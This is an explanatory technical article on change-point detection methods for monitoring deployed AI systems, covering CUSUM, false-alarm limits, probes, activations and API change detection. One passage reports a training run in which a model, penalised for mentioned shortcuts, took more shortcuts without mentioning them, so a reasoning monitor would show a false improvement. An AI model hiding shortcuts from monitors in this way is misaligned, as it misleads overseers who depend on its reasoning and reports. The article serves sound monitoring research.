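# Detecting changes in the average and the spread of high-dimensional data from deployed AI systems

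## The monitoring problem and its two kinds of error

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics for finding when a sequence of observations began to behave differently. Manufacturers have used it since the 1920s to notice when a machine starts making worse parts. A company that runs an AI system has a similar task. Each request to the system leaves a record, and the company wants to find out quickly when new records start to differ from earlier ones, perhaps because a software update went wrong or new users have arrived with different questions.

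AI systems need monitoring after release even if they were tested beforehand. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that developers run pre-release tests mostly in controlled settings, and that an AI system can respond differently to the same input. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, they list detecting drift, a departure from earlier behavior, among the open challenges and describe validated monitoring methods as still at an early stage.

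Two episodes at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how difficult monitoring can be. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The decline at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The company did not announce that it had found the root causes until September 12, in the incident record *Model output quality* (2025). InfoQ (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic's internal evaluations missed three further problems, this time in its coding tool Claude Code, partly because a set of tests was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. A drop that small can be detected only across many answers.

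### The stream and the baseline

A hypothetical chat model answers 10,000 requests a day. For each request, the operator's software records 64 numbers, called features, such as the length of the answer and the number of sources it cites. The 64 numbers for one request form a vector, and the sequence of these vectors is the *stream*.

The operator sets aside 5,000 requests, half a day's traffic, from a period when the model seemed to behave normally. This sample is the *baseline*, and the operator compares all later requests with it. The *change point* is the unknown moment, if any, when the stream starts to behave differently. The *detection delay* is the number of requests between the change point and the alarm. The operator can tolerate one false alarm per 300,000 requests, or one a month at this volume of traffic.

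Besides features that describe the input or output text, the stream can include numbers from activations, embeddings and probes. An *activation* is a vector of internal values that a neural network computes while processing an input. An *embedding* is a vector that a network produces to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a request concerns medicine.

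### Average and spread

The distribution of a feature describes which values occur and how often. Its average and spread matter most here, and both can be pictured on a graph with answer length on the horizontal axis and the number of cited sources on the vertical axis. Each request is one dot, and the 5,000 baseline requests form a cloud.

The *mean*, or average, is the center of the cloud. The *variance* of a feature is the average squared distance from its mean, and it measures how wide the cloud is along that feature's axis. Three answers of 90, 100 and 110 words have a mean of 100 and a variance of about 67, while answers of 10, 100 and 190 words have the same mean but a variance of 5,400. The *covariance* of two features describes the tilt of the cloud. For each request, we multiply the two features' differences from their means, then average these products over all requests. If long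 answers tend to cite more sources, the covariance is positive and the cloud slopes upward to the right.

A cloud of data points can widen or tilt while its center stays in place. If an update made half of the chat model's answers much shorter and the other half much longer, the average length could stay at 100 words, and an operator who watched only averages would miss the change. The *spread* of a stream with one feature is its variance. For a stream with many features, it is the covariance matrix, the table of all variances and covariances. A stream with 64 features has 64 means, but its spread consists of 64 variances and 2,016 covariances.

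### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

A monitor can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or fail to raise one after a change. In a continuing data stream, the monitor usually detects the change eventually because evidence of it keeps arriving, so statisticians measure the second error by the detection delay. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. The usual aim is therefore to make the delay as short as possible while holding false alarms to a stated rate.

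Repeating a standard statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose an operator compares the latest requests with the baseline once an hour and raises an alarm if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 24 independent tests have a 71% chance of producing at least one in a day (1 − 0.95²⁴). Dividing the 5% threshold by 24 lowers the daily chance to about 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm over a 30-day month is still 78%.

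What looks like a single test can also involve repeated testing. *Offline* detection means searching a finished record for a change. Stella Laurenzo did something similar in the Claude Code case, in an audit described by InfoQ that covered 6,852 session files and found that the tool had moved from researching first toward editing first. An analyst who does not know the date of a change has to try many dates, and each one is another chance to mistake random variation for a change. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, measured this effect on simulated records of 120 observations. Thresholds that gave an error rate of roughly 5% at one date fixed in advance gave 30% to 51% when applied to the largest value over all candidate dates. Thresholds that accounted for the whole search brought the rate back to about 5%.

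*Online* detection means deciding after each new observation whether to raise an alarm, using only the observations so far. Moen (2025), in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, explains that rerunning an offline search after every request soon becomes impractical, because the record keeps growing until each search takes longer than the gap between observations and memory runs out. The false-alarm problem would also remain, because each rerun is another test.

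### Two ways to limit false alarms

Statisticians use two kinds of limit on a monitor's errors. Setting a 5% error rate for each test would be wrong because the monitor keeps testing indefinitely.

The *average run length* (ARL) is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The chat model's operator wants an ARL of 300,000. This sounds like a promise of a quiet month, but it isn't one. Suppose that each request sets off a false alarm with probability 1/300,000, independently of the others. The waiting time then follows a geometric distribution, as does the number of rolls of a die before the first six. The chance of at least one false alarm within n requests is 1 − (1 − 1/300,000)ⁿ, which gives these figures:

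| Time since the monitor started | Requests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 week | 70,000 | 21% |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 63% |
| 90 days | 900,000 | 95% |

Half of all such monitors would raise a false alarm within 21 days. The average wait is 30 days because a minority of very long waits raises it.

Most real monitors carry evidence over from one observation to the next, so their alarms are not independent. The 63% still holds approximately for many of them. In *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007) proved that for a broad class of running statistics, the waiting time approaches an exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric, as the threshold rises. They also ran 100,000 simulations per threshold on data without any change. An exponential waiting time has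 a standard deviation equal to its mean, and in one of their settings the two were 396.8 and 397.2. Pollak and Tartakovsky conclude that the ARL is an exhaustive measure of false alarms, because when the waiting time is exponential, the ARL alone determines every value in the table above.

That conclusion assumes a known threshold, but a real operator has to estimate the threshold from a baseline. *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025) proves that the waiting time is then no longer geometric, because all later decisions share the same estimation error. Its distribution approaches a geometric one only as the baseline grows. The ARL can then be very misleading. As an extreme case, suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among the 5,000 baseline requests. If requests are independent and nothing changes, the paper's formula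 gives a chance of T/(5,000 + T) that at least one of the next T requests exceeds the threshold. That chance reaches one half after only 5,000 requests, or half a day. Yet the ARL is infinite, because a few baselines contain a value so extreme that almost nothing ever exceeds it, and these rare cases dominate the average.

The other kind of limit is on the *false-alarm probability*, the chance that the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed, either within a stated period or ever. A limit for a stated period converts easily to an ARL when the waiting time is roughly geometric. To keep the chance of a false alarm within the month at 5%, the chat model's operator would need an ARL of about 5.8 million requests, or 19 months of traffic.

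A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is much stricter. A monitor that meets it has a good chance of never raising an alarm on an unchanged stream, so its ARL is infinite and, as Song notes, it also satisfies every weaker limit. The reverse does not hold, because the geometric monitor in the table is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, however long its ARL.

This strict limit delays detection, most of all for changes that come late. One way to meet it is to divide the permitted 5% among all the moments at which a change might begin. Because the stream has no end, the shares must shrink over time, and a test that starts late needs stronger evidence. In Moen's method for a change in the mean of a single stream, the threshold rises with the logarithm of the time elapsed. The delay is then of the order of (σ²/φ²) × log(τ/δ), where σ is the scale of the noise, φ the size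 of the change, τ the change point and δ the permitted false-alarm probability. Halving the size of the change quadruples the delay. For the chat model with δ at 5%, Moen's bound on the delay is about 46% longer for a change after a year than for the same change after one day. Moen's delay matches a known lower bound for the worst case, so a better method could improve the constants but could not avoid the logarithm.

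The appropriate limit depends on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer spends an hour looking at some transcripts and then restarts the monitor, one false alarm a month is acceptable, and it is sensible to fix the ARL. If an alarm takes the service offline, the operator has reason to choose the stricter limit, even though it means longer detection delays.

### From telephone parts to language models

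According to NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, the subject began with telephone equipment on May 16, 1924, when Walter Shewhart of the Bell Telephone Laboratories issued a memorandum with a sketch of the first modern control chart, a plot of measurements over time with limits that mark off unusual values. The memo, reprinted in Hunter's *The First Control Chart*, describes a form meant to indicate "whether or not the product is satisfactory". With the customary limits at three standard deviations (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance) and normally distributed data, such a chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 points. But it tests each point separately, so it is slow to reveal a small shift that persists. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive observations instead. His method, CUSUM, is still the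 standard starting point for monitoring a single stream. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, optimal and nearly optimal procedures followed between the 1950s and the 1970s, and a 1971 paper by Lorden made the ARL the standard measure of false alarms.

Yao Xie, a professor at Georgia Tech who works on change-point detection, argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) that after release the question becomes whether the system's behavior has changed, rather than whether a particular answer is good. Users, prompts, document collections and the model itself all change over time, which often causes a lasting shift in behavior rather than isolated mistakes. Factories handle such shifts with statistical process control, and Xie proposes that operators of language models do the same. They would score each completed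 interaction for some property such as reliability or refusal, estimate how the score normally behaves, and raise an alarm when a running statistic crosses a threshold chosen to control false alarms. An alarm could lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature.

Xie's article sets out a program and contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the alarms would work. Xie does acknowledge the main obstacle, which is that each prompt in a conversation depends on the answers before it, whereas the simplest theory assumes independent observations. The choice of baseline is another difficulty. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, argue that groups of AI agents that influence one another drift naturally, which makes a fixed baseline useless. Song describes a weakness of baselines that move with the stream. Once the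 baseline and the recent data both come from after the change, they no longer differ, and a monitor that has kept no earlier evidence may never detect the change.

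## Choosing what to record from a deployed model

A monitor can detect a change only if it affects the numbers that the operator records. These can range from grades for finished answers to activations inside the model. Xie recommends starting with the prompt, the response, and any feedback from the user or a tool, all of which an observer can see from outside the model. Auditors can check these records, but internal values differ from model to model and the operator may not have access to them, so Xie treats internal values as an optional refinement.

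### The candidate streams

| Stream | Access needed | Changes it can show | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality or safety scores | Prompts and answers, plus a person or model to grade them | A rise or fall in the graded property | Changes in anything the grader ignores |
| Text features and embeddings | The text of prompts or answers | New topics, languages, styles or lengths | Small factual errors in otherwise similar text |
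| Token probabilities | An interface that returns them | Very small changes to the model or its software | Changes late in an answer, if the operator records only the first token |
| Raw activations | The servers that run the model | Changes in internal processing, even when the text stays similar | Faults in software that handles the text afterward |
| Probe scores | Activations, plus labeled examples to train the probe | A change in one chosen property | Changes in activations that leave the probe's score alone |
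| Sparse-autoencoder features | Activations, plus an autoencoder trained on the same model | Concepts that become more or less frequent | Variation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce |

Scores are the easiest stream to interpret. After an alarm on a refusal score, the engineer knows to look at refusals. The weakness of scores is that they also depend on the grader. If the grader is a language model and its provider updates it, the scores can shift even though the chat model hasn't changed.

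Text features can be computed without a grader. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared the distributions of linguistic and psycholinguistic features in samples of generated text. With these simple features and a statistical test, they could distinguish between six language models, five from OpenAI and one from Meta. Embeddings capture meaning more broadly, but the embeddings of different texts share a large component. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) subtracts the mean embedding before measuring spread, because the mean direction otherwise dominates the measurement. Computing a covariance matrix includes this subtraction by definition, but computing raw cosine similarities does not.

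The main reason to record activations is that it costs little. Grading every answer with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the system. The chat model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to that cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so if users start to send longer prompts, a probe's scores may shift because it makes more mistakes.

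A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers can often attach a meaning to a feature, which makes an alarm easier to explain. However, the approximation leaves out part of the activation. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) studied how activations at different tokens of a text resemble one another in five open models. Removing every active feature reduced this resemblance by only 44% to 68%, which they attribute to imperfect reconstruction. A monitor that records only these features would miss a change in the part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct.

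For the chat model with 64 features, a reasonable start is to use text features and scores for most of them and probe scores for the rest, covering properties the operator cares about. Raw activations take more preparation.

### Live traffic and fixed prompts

The operator also has to choose which requests to record. In live traffic, a change in the users can look like a change in the model. For example, the average answer gets longer when students return from their holidays and ask for help with essays, or when an update makes the model wordier. Recording features of the prompts as well as the answers helps distinguish the two, but two sets of prompts can look alike on 64 features and still differ.

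Sending the same prompts repeatedly removes this ambiguity. If the prompts do not depend on the date or on a web search, any change in the answers must come from the model or from the software and hardware that run it. But fixed prompts cannot show what users are doing, and they test only part of the model's behavior.

Recording both streams helps distinguish changes in the model from changes in its users. If both streams change, the model is the more likely cause. If only live traffic changes, the users are the more likely cause, although the model may have changed in a way that the fixed prompts do not reveal.

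### Detecting a changed model from a single token

Many companies use another company's model through an API, an interface for sending requests over the internet. The provider can change the model without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before producing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Further training and most other modifications affect weights throughout the model, so they usually change these values.

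The log probabilities also fluctuate when the model has not changed, because a server processes each request together with others and may send successive requests to different hardware. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests in each of two periods. The test statistic is the mean, across tokens, of the absolute difference between the two averages. A permutation test shuffles the requests between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a statistic at least as large as the observed one.

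To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. They reported the AUC, the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The yearly costs below assume one check per hour at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
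|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that alters the weights far less than ordinary training.

The researchers then followed 189 endpoints, each a model as served by one provider, for more than four months, making about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would have raised almost 19,000 false alarms if nothing had changed. They instead required a score at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, as well as a minimum absolute size, and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. The researchers asked four providers, of which two did not reply and two declined to give details. Each comparison set the latest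 24 samples against the 24 before them, so the test could have missed a slow drift, for the reason Song gives about moving baselines.

Only 23% of the endpoints that they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement with a method called B3IT, which needs only the first token of each answer. It depends on finding prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable answer:

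1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose its most probable token.
2. Keep five prompts that produced more than one answer. These are the near ties.
3. Send each of them 50 times to obtain a baseline.
4. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the frequencies of the answers with the baseline.

When tokens are tied for most likely, a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model picks the same token every time. When one token is far ahead, the same change has no visible effect. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of a small change falls to zero if one token leads, but if tokens are tied, it grows without limit for almost every direction in which the weights could move.

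A single prompt would still be unreliable, because three answers from an evenly balanced tie all agree a quarter of the time by chance. B3IT therefore averages the total variation distance over the five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency and runs from 0 to 1. On altered open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The closest text-only competitor reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

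Chauvin and colleagues also watched 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. The provider's public changelog confirms one of the eight, the replacement of a Mistral model by a different one.

That rule would miss some serious faults. At their peak, the Claude bugs of 2025 affected 16% of requests to one model, according to the same paper. A fault that affects 16% of requests at random can move the distribution of answers by at most 0.16, which is too little to move a balanced tie past the threshold of 0.5. The operator of the chat model could catch such a fault by sending more requests per check and lowering the threshold, since even 1,000 one-token requests a day cost little.

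### The statistical shape of activations

Operators who run their own model can record activations, but these break several assumptions that make testing easy. A typical activation has thousands of coordinates, yet in some layers almost all the variation lies along one direction. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured this in six models with the participation ratio, the effective number of directions that carry the variation. The ratio was 1.02 out of a possible 3,584 in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and 113 out of 512 in the last layer of the small model Pythia-70m. Operators therefore have to measure it for their own model and layer. Where it is close to 1, a test based on overall distance responds mainly to one direction and is barely sensitive to changes in the others.

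A few coordinates also take enormous values. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 versions of open models. In 20 of them, at least one coordinate exceeded both 100 and a thousand times the median size in the same vector. The sizes differ greatly between models:

| Model | Largest value | Median size in the same vector |
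|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 696,320 | 31.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 |

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that these spikes occupy fixed coordinates and depend little on the input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that they concentrate at a single token position, whereas Quemy describes large, nearly constant values at every token. Because these accounts differ, it is worth plotting the activations from a few requests before deciding how to treat the spikes.

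The activations at different tokens of a text depend on one another. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. The dependence also changed with position in the text, and later activations varied in more dimensions than early ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the correlation between tokens faded more slowly in deeper layers, and that part of it did not fade because all tokens of a text share a component.

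### From token activations to one vector per request

Because of this dependence, the operator should record one vector per request rather than one per token. If any two tokens in a request have a correlation of 0.1, the average of n tokens is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent tokens, which is about ten when n is 1,000. A test that treated the 1,000 tokens as independent would greatly underestimate the random variation and raise many false alarms. Token statistics also depend on position, so a stream of token vectors would keep changing within each request.

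Combining the token vectors of a request into one vector is called *pooling*. The simplest choice is to take the activation at one position, such as the last token of the prompt. This keeps requests comparable but leaves out the tokens of the answer. Averaging over all tokens of the answer includes them but dilutes brief events. If a probe scores 20 consecutive tokens at 10 and the other 3,980 at 0, the average is only 0.05. Kramár and colleagues obtained better results on long prompts with methods that keep the strongest part of the signal, such as averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average, which gives 10 in this example. The drawback of a maximum for change detection is that a longer text has more chances of a high value, so the pooled score can rise merely because users write more.

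Averages also depend on request length if one position has a spike. A value of 696,320 adds 696 to the average over a 1,000-token request but only 348 over a 2,000-token request, and both are far above the usual values. The pooled coordinate then mostly measures request length. Leaving the affected position out of the average solves this, and the operator can record length as a separate feature.

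*Clipping* limits the influence of extreme values by replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. With a common limit of 100 for raw values, a coordinate near 700,000 would always be recorded as 100, so the monitor would not detect the value falling by half. It is better to clip after subtracting each coordinate's baseline mean and dividing by its baseline standard deviation, with a limit of, say, five standard deviations. The number of clipped coordinates can serve as an extra feature, so that a surge of extreme requests remains visible.

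The pooled vector is still too long for many tests. A covariance matrix for 3,584 coordinates has 6.4 million distinct entries, and a baseline of 5,000 requests is too small to estimate them well. A matrix for 64 features has 2,080. The usual way to reduce the number of features is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the largest variance.

The directions of largest variance may have little to do with what the model does. Quemy pushed the final activations of OpenAI's GPT-2 the same distance along different directions and measured the effect on the predicted next token. Pushes along the eight directions of largest variance had about a fifth of the effect of pushes in random directions. Pushes along directions selected for their influence on the output had about 50 times the effect of the high-variance ones. In the last layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, the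 high-variance and influential directions roughly coincided, so the problem depends on the model.

PCA can also discard directions that capture a property the operator cares about. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined the direction that a probe used to separate true from false statements. This direction accounted for 7.5% of the variance on average across nine tasks, and only 0.5% in one of them. The highest-variance direction orthogonal to it accounted for 27% on average. An operator who cares about truthfulness should therefore record the probe's direction and use PCA only to choose the remaining directions.

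Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, offer another way to shorten the vector. They replace the 2,048 to 4,096 raw coordinates with the angles between a request's activation and those of 300 or 600 fixed example texts, called anchors. On a safety task, probes that used these angles had an AUC of 0.949, against 0.965 for ordinary probes, but they kept their accuracy better after model updates because the operator can run the anchors through the new model and obtain comparable coordinates. This is a disadvantage for a monitor meant to detect updates, since recomputing the anchors can cancel part of the change.

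Whatever the method, the operator should fix the projection before collecting the baseline. Refitting it later changes the meaning of the features and can itself look like a change in the stream.

### When the record and the behavior come apart

A recorded quantity can change while the behavior it stands for stays the same. When Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities, they saw one endpoint's tokens change but not the probabilities. They suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. The same can happen with activations. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) found that pushing activations along many directions barely affects the model's predictions. At almost every layer, pushes along the influential directions had effects orders of magnitude larger. An alarm on raw activations is therefore a reason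 to check the model's answers before concluding that anything went wrong.

It is more dangerous when a record appears to improve but the behavior does not. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted mentions of shortcuts would have detected the drop, and its operator could easily have mistaken it for an improvement. To detect unmentioned shortcuts, an operator should also check the finished work, for example by running code against tests that the model has not seen.

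## Testing one stream for a change in mean or variance

The simplest monitor tests one feature of the chat model at a time. It subtracts the feature's baseline mean from each value and divides by the baseline standard deviation. As long as nothing changes, the standardized feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We assume for now that its values are independent and normally distributed.

### Page's running sum

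Suppose the operator knew the feature's density before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where log is the natural logarithm. It is positive when x is more probable under the new distribution than the old one. If the change came just after request k, the evidence for it by request n is the sum ℓ(xₖ₊₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ).

The operator does not know k, so Page's CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or 0 if every sum is negative. There is no need to try all the starting points again after each request. The best sum so far either gains one more term or, if that would make it negative, gives way to a fresh start at 0. Writing Wₙ for the best sum after n requests, this gives

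Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold. It stores one number and makes one addition per request.

The average of ℓ(x) is negative before the change and positive after it, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. After the change, this average equals the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the new distribution from the old, which measures how easily data from the new distribution can be distinguished from data from the old. The running sum therefore stays near zero until the change and then climbs.

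If the feature starts with mean 0 and variance 1 and moves to mean μ and variance σ², the amount added at each request is, in the form used by Parakulum and Li (2025) in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance*,

ℓ(x) = x²/2 − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) − ½ log σ².

For a rise of 0.5 in the mean alone, this simplifies to 0.5x − 0.125. For a rise in the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 with no change in the mean, it becomes 0.278x² − 0.405. Here are both sums on six invented values:

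| Request | Value x | Added to mean CUSUM | Mean CUSUM | Added to variance CUSUM | Variance CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.53 | 0 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −2.1 | −1.18 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 2.72 |
| 6 | −1.6 | −0.93 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 3.03 |

From the third request on, the values lie far from zero on both sides. High and low values cancel in the mean CUSUM, but both add to the variance CUSUM because it depends on x².

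### How long detection takes

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, first proved that simple rules of this kind are close to the best possible. *Beyond boundaries* sets out the argument, which begins with a single test that adds up ℓ(x) from one fixed request onward. If nothing has changed, the chance that this sum ever reaches log γ is at most 1/γ. CUSUM is equivalent to starting such a test at every request and stopping when any of the sums reaches log γ. Lorden proved that this combination has an ARL of at least γ.

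After the change, the sum grows on average by the KL divergence D at each request. To a first approximation, the delay is therefore

delay ≈ log(ARL) / D.

Lorden also proved that, as the ARL grows, no other monitor with the same ARL can improve on this when the delay is averaged under the worst change point and earlier data. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) made this approximate result exact by proving that, if the threshold makes the ARL exactly equal to the target, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of all monitors with that ARL or a longer one. Xie and colleagues state this result for a slightly modified CUSUM whose value can fall below zero, but the two versions raise alarms at the same times when the threshold is positive.

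The proofs assume that the operator knows both distributions. They also depend on judging a monitor by its worst case, which Xie and colleagues call pessimistic. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all starting points, whereas CUSUM takes the largest. In a comparison described in *Beyond boundaries*, Shiryaev–Roberts had a shorter average delay for changes that come late, while CUSUM was faster for early ones.

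For the chat model's ARL of 300,000, log(ARL) is 12.6, and the formula gives these delays:

| Change in the standardized feature | KL divergence | Delay in requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 0.125 | 101 |
| Mean rises by 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,522 |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.5 | 0.220 | 57 |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.1 | 0.0097 | 1,302 |
| Variance doubles | 0.153 | 82 |
| Variance halves | 0.097 | 131 |

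At 10,000 requests a day, 101 requests arrive in about 15 minutes. Small changes take much longer to detect, because a mean shift one fifth as large needs 25 times as many requests. The ARL affects the delay much less. Multiplying it by ten adds only 2.3 to the threshold, which lengthens every delay in the table by 18%.

A halved variance takes longer to detect than a doubled one because each small value is weak evidence. Even an observation of exactly zero adds only 0.35 to the sum, so an alarm needs at least 37 requests. When the variance rises, a few large values can provide most of the evidence.

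These delays are somewhat longer than necessary, because a threshold of log γ guarantees an ARL of at least γ and usually gives a much longer one. For a mean shift of 0.5 and an ARL of 1,000, log γ is 6.9. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control that is New, Nonparametric, Simple* (Conover, Tercero-Gómez and Cordero-Franco, 2019) reproduces a table of simulated limits that gives a value equivalent to 4.3. For an ARL of 300,000, a standard approximation that agrees with that table gives a threshold of about 10 instead of 12.6, which shortens the delay from 101 requests to about 76.

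An operator also needs a separate CUSUM for each direction of change, because a sum built to detect a rise in the mean falls when the mean drops. Detecting rises and falls in both the mean and the variance takes four sums, and each adds false alarms. Raising the threshold from log γ to log 4γ (from 12.6 to 14.0) restores the false-alarm guarantee for all four together and lengthens the delays by 11%.

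### A change that leaves the average alone

Suppose that after an update, 5% of the chat model's requests move by 4 standard deviations, half of them up and half down. For example, some answers might become far too long and equally many far too short. The mean stays at 0, but the variance rises to 1 + 0.05 × 4² = 1.8. A variance CUSUM designed for that rise needs about 119 requests, or 17 minutes, to detect it.

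After this change, the mean CUSUM's sum still falls by 0.125 per request on average. The greater spread makes the sum more likely to cross the threshold by chance, but the average wait for an alarm is roughly 20,000 requests, or two days.

The variance CUSUM works here because a change in variance is a change in the mean of the squared deviation. The amount it adds depends on x only through x², so it tests whether the average squared deviation has risen from 1. An operator who already has software for detecting a change in a mean can run it on the squared deviations.

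A test for a change in variance alone does not use all the evidence. A CUSUM built for this exact mixture of ordinary and displaced requests would need only about 64 requests to detect the change, because one value near 4 is much stronger evidence for displaced requests than for a general widening, but the operator would have to know the mixture in advance.

### Changes of spread in real models

A fault that badly damages a minority of answers changes both the mean and the variance of a quality score, because it moves those answers away from the rest. The Claude bugs of 2025, for example, affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. If we assume the bugs lowered the score by 2 standard deviations for those requests and left the others unchanged, the mean would fall by 0.32 and the variance would rise from 1 to 1.54. A CUSUM built for the fall in the mean alone would take about 246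 requests to detect the fault, while one built for both changes would take about 120.

A model's outputs can also become less varied. When a small change to the weights breaks one of the near ties between two tokens that B3IT relies on, the model can start giving the same token every time. If the feature is 1 for one token and 0 for the other, its variance falls from 0.25 to 0 and its mean changes from 0.5 to 0 or 1.

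That link between mean and variance holds for every yes-or-no feature. If a share p of the values are 1, the variance is p(1 − p). In Google's training run with the misapplied penalty, the rise in unmentioned shortcuts increased the variance of the corresponding feature from 0.10 to 0.23. A variance test would have added nothing to a test of the share. Separate variance tests are worthwhile for features with many possible values, such as answer length or a graded score.

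### Heavy tails

Squaring makes the variance CUSUM very sensitive to outliers. In the version designed to detect a standard deviation of 1.5, a single value 6.9 standard deviations from the mean adds more than 12.6, enough to raise an alarm on its own. Values that extreme practically never occur in a normal distribution.

Many real measurements have heavier tails. A common model for them is Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve but produces extreme values more often. Once standardized, it produces a value at least that far from the mean about once in 3,200 observations, so the chat model's operator would get at least three false alarms a day instead of one a month. The mean CUSUM is affected much less, because a single value would have to lie 25 standard deviations above the mean to set it off, which happens about once in 4 million observations.

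Heavy tails can also make tests of the mean less reliable. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) applied a test to finished records with noise from the same t distribution. The paper calls its test CUSUM, but the test compares the averages before and after each possible change point. The heavy tails raised the false-positive rate, mainly through false detections near the start or end of the record, where one of the two averages is calculated from few observations. Requiring a minimum number of observations on each side of the possible change point reduced the problem.

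Raising the threshold of the variance CUSUM would reduce false alarms but lengthen detection delays. The squared deviation is also noisier for the t distribution, with a variance of 8 compared with 2 for normal data. A monitor that averages squared deviations therefore needs about four times as many requests to detect the same small change in variance.

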